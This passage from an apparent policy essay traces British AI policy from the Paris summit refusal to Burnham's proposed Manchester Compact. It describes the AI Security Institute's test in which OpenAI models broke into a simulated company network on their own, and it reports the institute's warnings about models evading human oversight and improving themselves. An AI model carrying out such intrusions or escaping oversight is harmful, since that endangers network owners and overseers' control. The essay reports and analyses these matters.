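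Feryal Clark, another technology minister, gave a more useful answer on 7 March to a question about Britain's international reputation. Clark (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that reflected its commitment to balance opportunity with security, but could not reach agreement on every part. Her answer is the best public evidence that British officials tried to change the statement before rejecting it, though it does not show what they proposed.

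Clark also said that Britain had signed an agreement in Paris on "the impact of AI on the workforce", and others on sustainability and cybersecurity. This appears to conflict with the newsletter report that Britain did not sign the summit's statement on work. A minister's written answer to Parliament deserves more weight than that newsletter, but Clark did not name the agreement and may have meant a different text. She listed the international bodies in which Britain remained active, but did not assess how refusing to sign the summit statement had affected Britain's reputation.

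Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who co-chairs a cross-party group on AI, raised the refusal in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, on 29 April. He had already discussed it on Chatham House's podcast *Independent Thinking* (2025). According to Hansard (2025), the official record of debates, he asked whether a government that had signed in Seoul was "going backwards", and what confidence the refusal could give in the delayed AI bill. Vallance replied "Most certainly not" and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on new models and its links with similar bodies abroad.

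Baroness Kramer, also a Liberal Democrat, then asked why Britain had not signed and which words the government had wanted to remove. A list of those words would have shown whether Britain shared the reported American objections. The government's two standing complaints, on global governance and national security, were about what the text lacked, but MLex reported that the minister responsible for AI had also said on the day of the refusal that Britain disagreed with parts of the text. Vallance did not identify those parts, but offered to write to Kramer with "the precise details".

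It is unclear whether he sent that letter, and its contents are not on the public record. The next known letter came from a different minister. During questions on AI and the news media on 7 July, the Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, praised the "landmark" Paris declaration and asked why the government had refused to sign it. Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, said the government wanted AI to work for everyone and promised to write, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

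In the letter of 24 July, Twycross (2025) repeated the February explanation almost word for word. She added that security was "a vital part of AI's future" and that future legislation would have to fit a broader global approach. She did not identify any passage Britain disliked or any sentence it had wanted to add, and she left out the agreement on the workforce that Clark had mentioned. Her department does not lead on AI, so officials may have given her the agreed wording, although the government had had more than five months to prepare an example.

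Britain did not name even one security threat that the signatories should have discussed, although it had listed several at Bletchley. Diplomats often keep negotiating positions private, and Britain may not have wanted to embarrass France by publishing rejected amendments. That would explain why it did not disclose exact wording, but it is a weaker excuse for not naming threats that were already public.

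Most of the recorded challenge came from the Lords. Clark answered a question from the Commons, but the named critics, Clement-Jones, Kramer and Effingham, were all peers. Clement-Jones and Kramer, both Liberal Democrats, were the most persistent and treated the refusal as something the government had to justify. The Conservatives' view is less clear. Effingham asked why Britain had rejected a text he admired, but his colleagues Lord Holmes and Viscount Camrose used the April session to ask about the AI bill, and Camrose had also asked about it during the summit, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*. These interventions do not establish an official position for either party.

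Nobody mentioned the refusal when peers debated the global governance of AI on 23 June 2026, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Peers asked about a Council of Europe convention that Britain had signed but not ratified, American restrictions on foreign access to advanced models, and the UN's forthcoming dialogue in Geneva. The minister said that Britain would share its best practice through such dialogues, "including with the UN".

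## How British AI policy moved from safety towards growth and security

British ministers were already presenting AI mainly as a source of economic growth a month before the Paris summit. After the summit, they renamed the country's AI testing body, narrowed its task, and kept postponing a law they had promised. In late 2026 a new prime minister made the control of frontier AI a priority of British diplomacy again.

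### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Matt Clifford, the government's AI adviser, made 50 recommendations in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology department, DSIT, published on 13 January 2025. The government agreed to carry out all of them, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*. Clifford worked from four principles, none of them about reducing risk: Britain should side with innovators in everything it does, use public contracts to spread AI, attract capital and talent, and build on its existing strengths.

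Ministers also wanted regulators to help the industry grow. Departments would ask regulators with significant AI work to report publicly on how they promoted innovation, according to SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan*. *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a review by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". The government already had a policy on opportunity when No 10 complained a month later that the Paris statement did not reflect it.

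However, Clifford recommended that ministers keep supporting the AI Safety Institute and help it grow. He treated testing and regulation partly as ways to make people trust AI enough to use it. Kyle, introducing the plan, wanted Britain to lead on AI's opportunities "as we have done on AI safety".

### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025, three days after the refusal, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a recent example of how unpredictable AI development could be (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

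Kyle (2025) explained the institute's new name more fully in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He wrote that it better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, according to the UK government.

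In the same press release, the government ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. The Bletchley Declaration lists bias among many issues for governments to address, so this did narrow the scope of the government's work, but bias had never been central to the work on frontier AI.

Loss of control remained part of the institute's remit, though a less prominent part. In a written statement of 24 February, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle cited a warning in the International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He said nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but Britain could not ignore them.

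The renaming makes the government's security complaint about the Paris statement more believable. Officials almost certainly needed more than three days to prepare the new team, the Munich speech and the agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth that accompanied the renaming, so the government was probably moving towards security before it refused to sign. Kyle's examples also included weapons and cyberattacks, two of the subjects missing from the Paris statement.

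The move from safety towards security also suited Washington. In the same week as Vance's speech at the summit, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and ruled out work there on bias and free speech. Officials may have had the new American administration in mind, even if they had planned the changes before Vance spoke.

AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treats the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of frontier AI, which have serious risks of their own. In a Commons debate in December 2025, an MP objected to the apparent shift from safety to security and wanted ministers to give them "equal importance", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). The institute's later work suggests that it continued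 to study accidents and uncontrolled models, which weakens this objection.

### What the institute tests now

When Kyle announced the institute's new name, he said its work would not change, but its testing of frontier AI became more ambitious. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. That May, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

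Ministers were increasingly worried about these models. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that AI was becoming able to find weaknesses in computer systems, a task that had previously required rare expertise.

The institute soon had much stronger evidence of this. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, this one, called Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted weak path for models to find, and its defences were stronger.

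The institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The results were lopsided:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
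| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its test networks before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his team had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

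The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore measured the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could make them do. It still showed very fast progress, because the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April.

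This is the kind of government testing that Britain had promoted at Bletchley, and the institute is now much better at it. Its influence over what companies do after the tests is less certain. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in mid-November, before OpenAI launched the model, but published the full results only after the launch. OpenAI had itself rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, but the institute had no legal power to delay the release.

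The institute also cannot require companies to give it access to their models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Kyle had said during the Paris summit that mandatory testing would go ahead, but companies could still refuse almost two years later.

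### The AI bill that did not arrive

Before coming to power, Labour had promised to close this gap. Its 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). In that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, ministers said they would establish "the appropriate legislation" for these developers.

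In published evidence to Parliament's human rights committee, a witness said the government had reportedly delayed a consultation on the AI bill until the new year. The witness said ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

The 2026 King's Speech did not include an AI bill, according to *AI*, by the campaign group Glitch. Ministers instead announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would strengthen regulators' duty to support growth. When the Conservative peer Lord Holmes led a debate on AI regulation on 4 June, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, began with AI's "transformative potential" for public services and the economy. She then said Britain could realise these benefits only if people used AI securely (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

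Two parliamentary committees asked the government to do more that autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, bans on some uses and a single oversight body with power to punish companies. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) notes that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. The committee focused mostly on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions, which are closer to the Paris statement than to the institute's new remit.

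The committee also said Britain should "seek to be party to international declarations and agreements on AI safety". This sounds like mild criticism of the Paris refusal, although the Paris statement had so little on safety that a supporter of the refusal could agree with the committee. The government had made no commitments by the deadline for its reply, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

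The Commons business committee paid more attention to frontier AI. In Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps. These included:

- no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds
- no legal right for the government to examine models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
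- no duty to report serious incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment

Ministers in Seoul had planned to start closing the first gap, the lack of thresholds. Britain could fairly have complained in February 2025 that the Paris signatories had dropped the subject. But it is hard to believe that the absence of thresholds from a non-binding text was a decisive objection, because Britain still had none in its own law 21 months later.

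A more sympathetic explanation for the delay is that ministers may have feared a strict law would end Britain's early access to models or provoke a dispute with Trump. The most advanced developers are mostly American, and the institute depends on their cooperation. Ministers could therefore have taken security seriously and still had a reason to keep testing voluntary.

### A deal with Washington and a signature in New Delhi

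The government sought closer technology ties with the United States after the Paris summit. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two countries signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement on AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear energy. They planned joint research and closer cooperation between the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Three months later, the US government suspended the deal during wider trade disputes, including one over Britain's tax on large digital companies.

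The deal shows how much Britain valued good relations with American technology companies and the Trump administration. It also shows that a friendly gesture had limited effect, since the refusal in Paris did not protect Britain from American pressure later that year. Neither point proves what ministers were thinking in February, before negotiations on the deal had produced anything.

Britain and the United States both endorsed the declaration from the next AI summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Like the Paris statement, it was non-binding and general. The signatories supported secure and trustworthy AI, but relied on voluntary measures and did not set thresholds for severe risk or require governments to test frontier models.

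Britain signed the New Delhi statement even though it was also vague and weak on security, which suggests that those faults alone did not stop it signing in Paris. The most obvious difference was that the United States also signed in New Delhi. This fits the theory that Britain had not wanted to stand apart from its ally, but does not prove it. The texts differed, and British ministers may have disliked particular passages in the Paris one. A second refusal would also have made Britain look uninterested in the summits it had founded.

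### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. By September, he was proposing to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. He presented Britain as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Burnham gave details on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute also warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human involvement, and that there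 was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute was therefore still studying loss of control after its change of name.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Most revive promises from Bletchley and Seoul that the Paris signatories had left out or mentioned only in general terms.

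| Proposed guardrail | Earlier promise | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Ministers in Seoul treated models that evade human oversight as a severe risk | Nothing on loss of control |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Governments at Bletchley wanted more transparency from developers | A general promise to continue work on transparency |
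| Independent experts check that developers manage risks | Governments at Bletchley wanted better safety tests | Nothing on government testing of models |
| AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Governments at Bletchley and Seoul warned of deliberate misuse | Much on benefits, nothing on weapons or cyberattacks |

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The government had just put another £500 million towards frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with tougher rules for essential services and data centres. That bill would help organisations withstand attacks, but it is not the law on AI developers that Labour promised in 2024.

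The compact shows that a British government could say plainly what it thought a good international text should contain, but it is weaker evidence of what Starmer's government wanted in Paris. By the time of the compact, Burnham was prime minister, AI models were far more capable, and the government was dealing with the aftermath of a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled. He said it was "unbelievable" how much more prominent the subject had become since July.

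He was also more willing to disagree openly with Washington. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The American equivalent of the AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

Burnham hopes that leaders will sign the compact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). He accepts that the world cannot wait that long to act, and the institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The business committee has also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety.

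The G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China, France and India. They could easily reduce the four guardrails to language as general as the Paris statement's. As host, Britain would then have to choose between a weaker text that the United States might sign and a stronger one that it probably would not.
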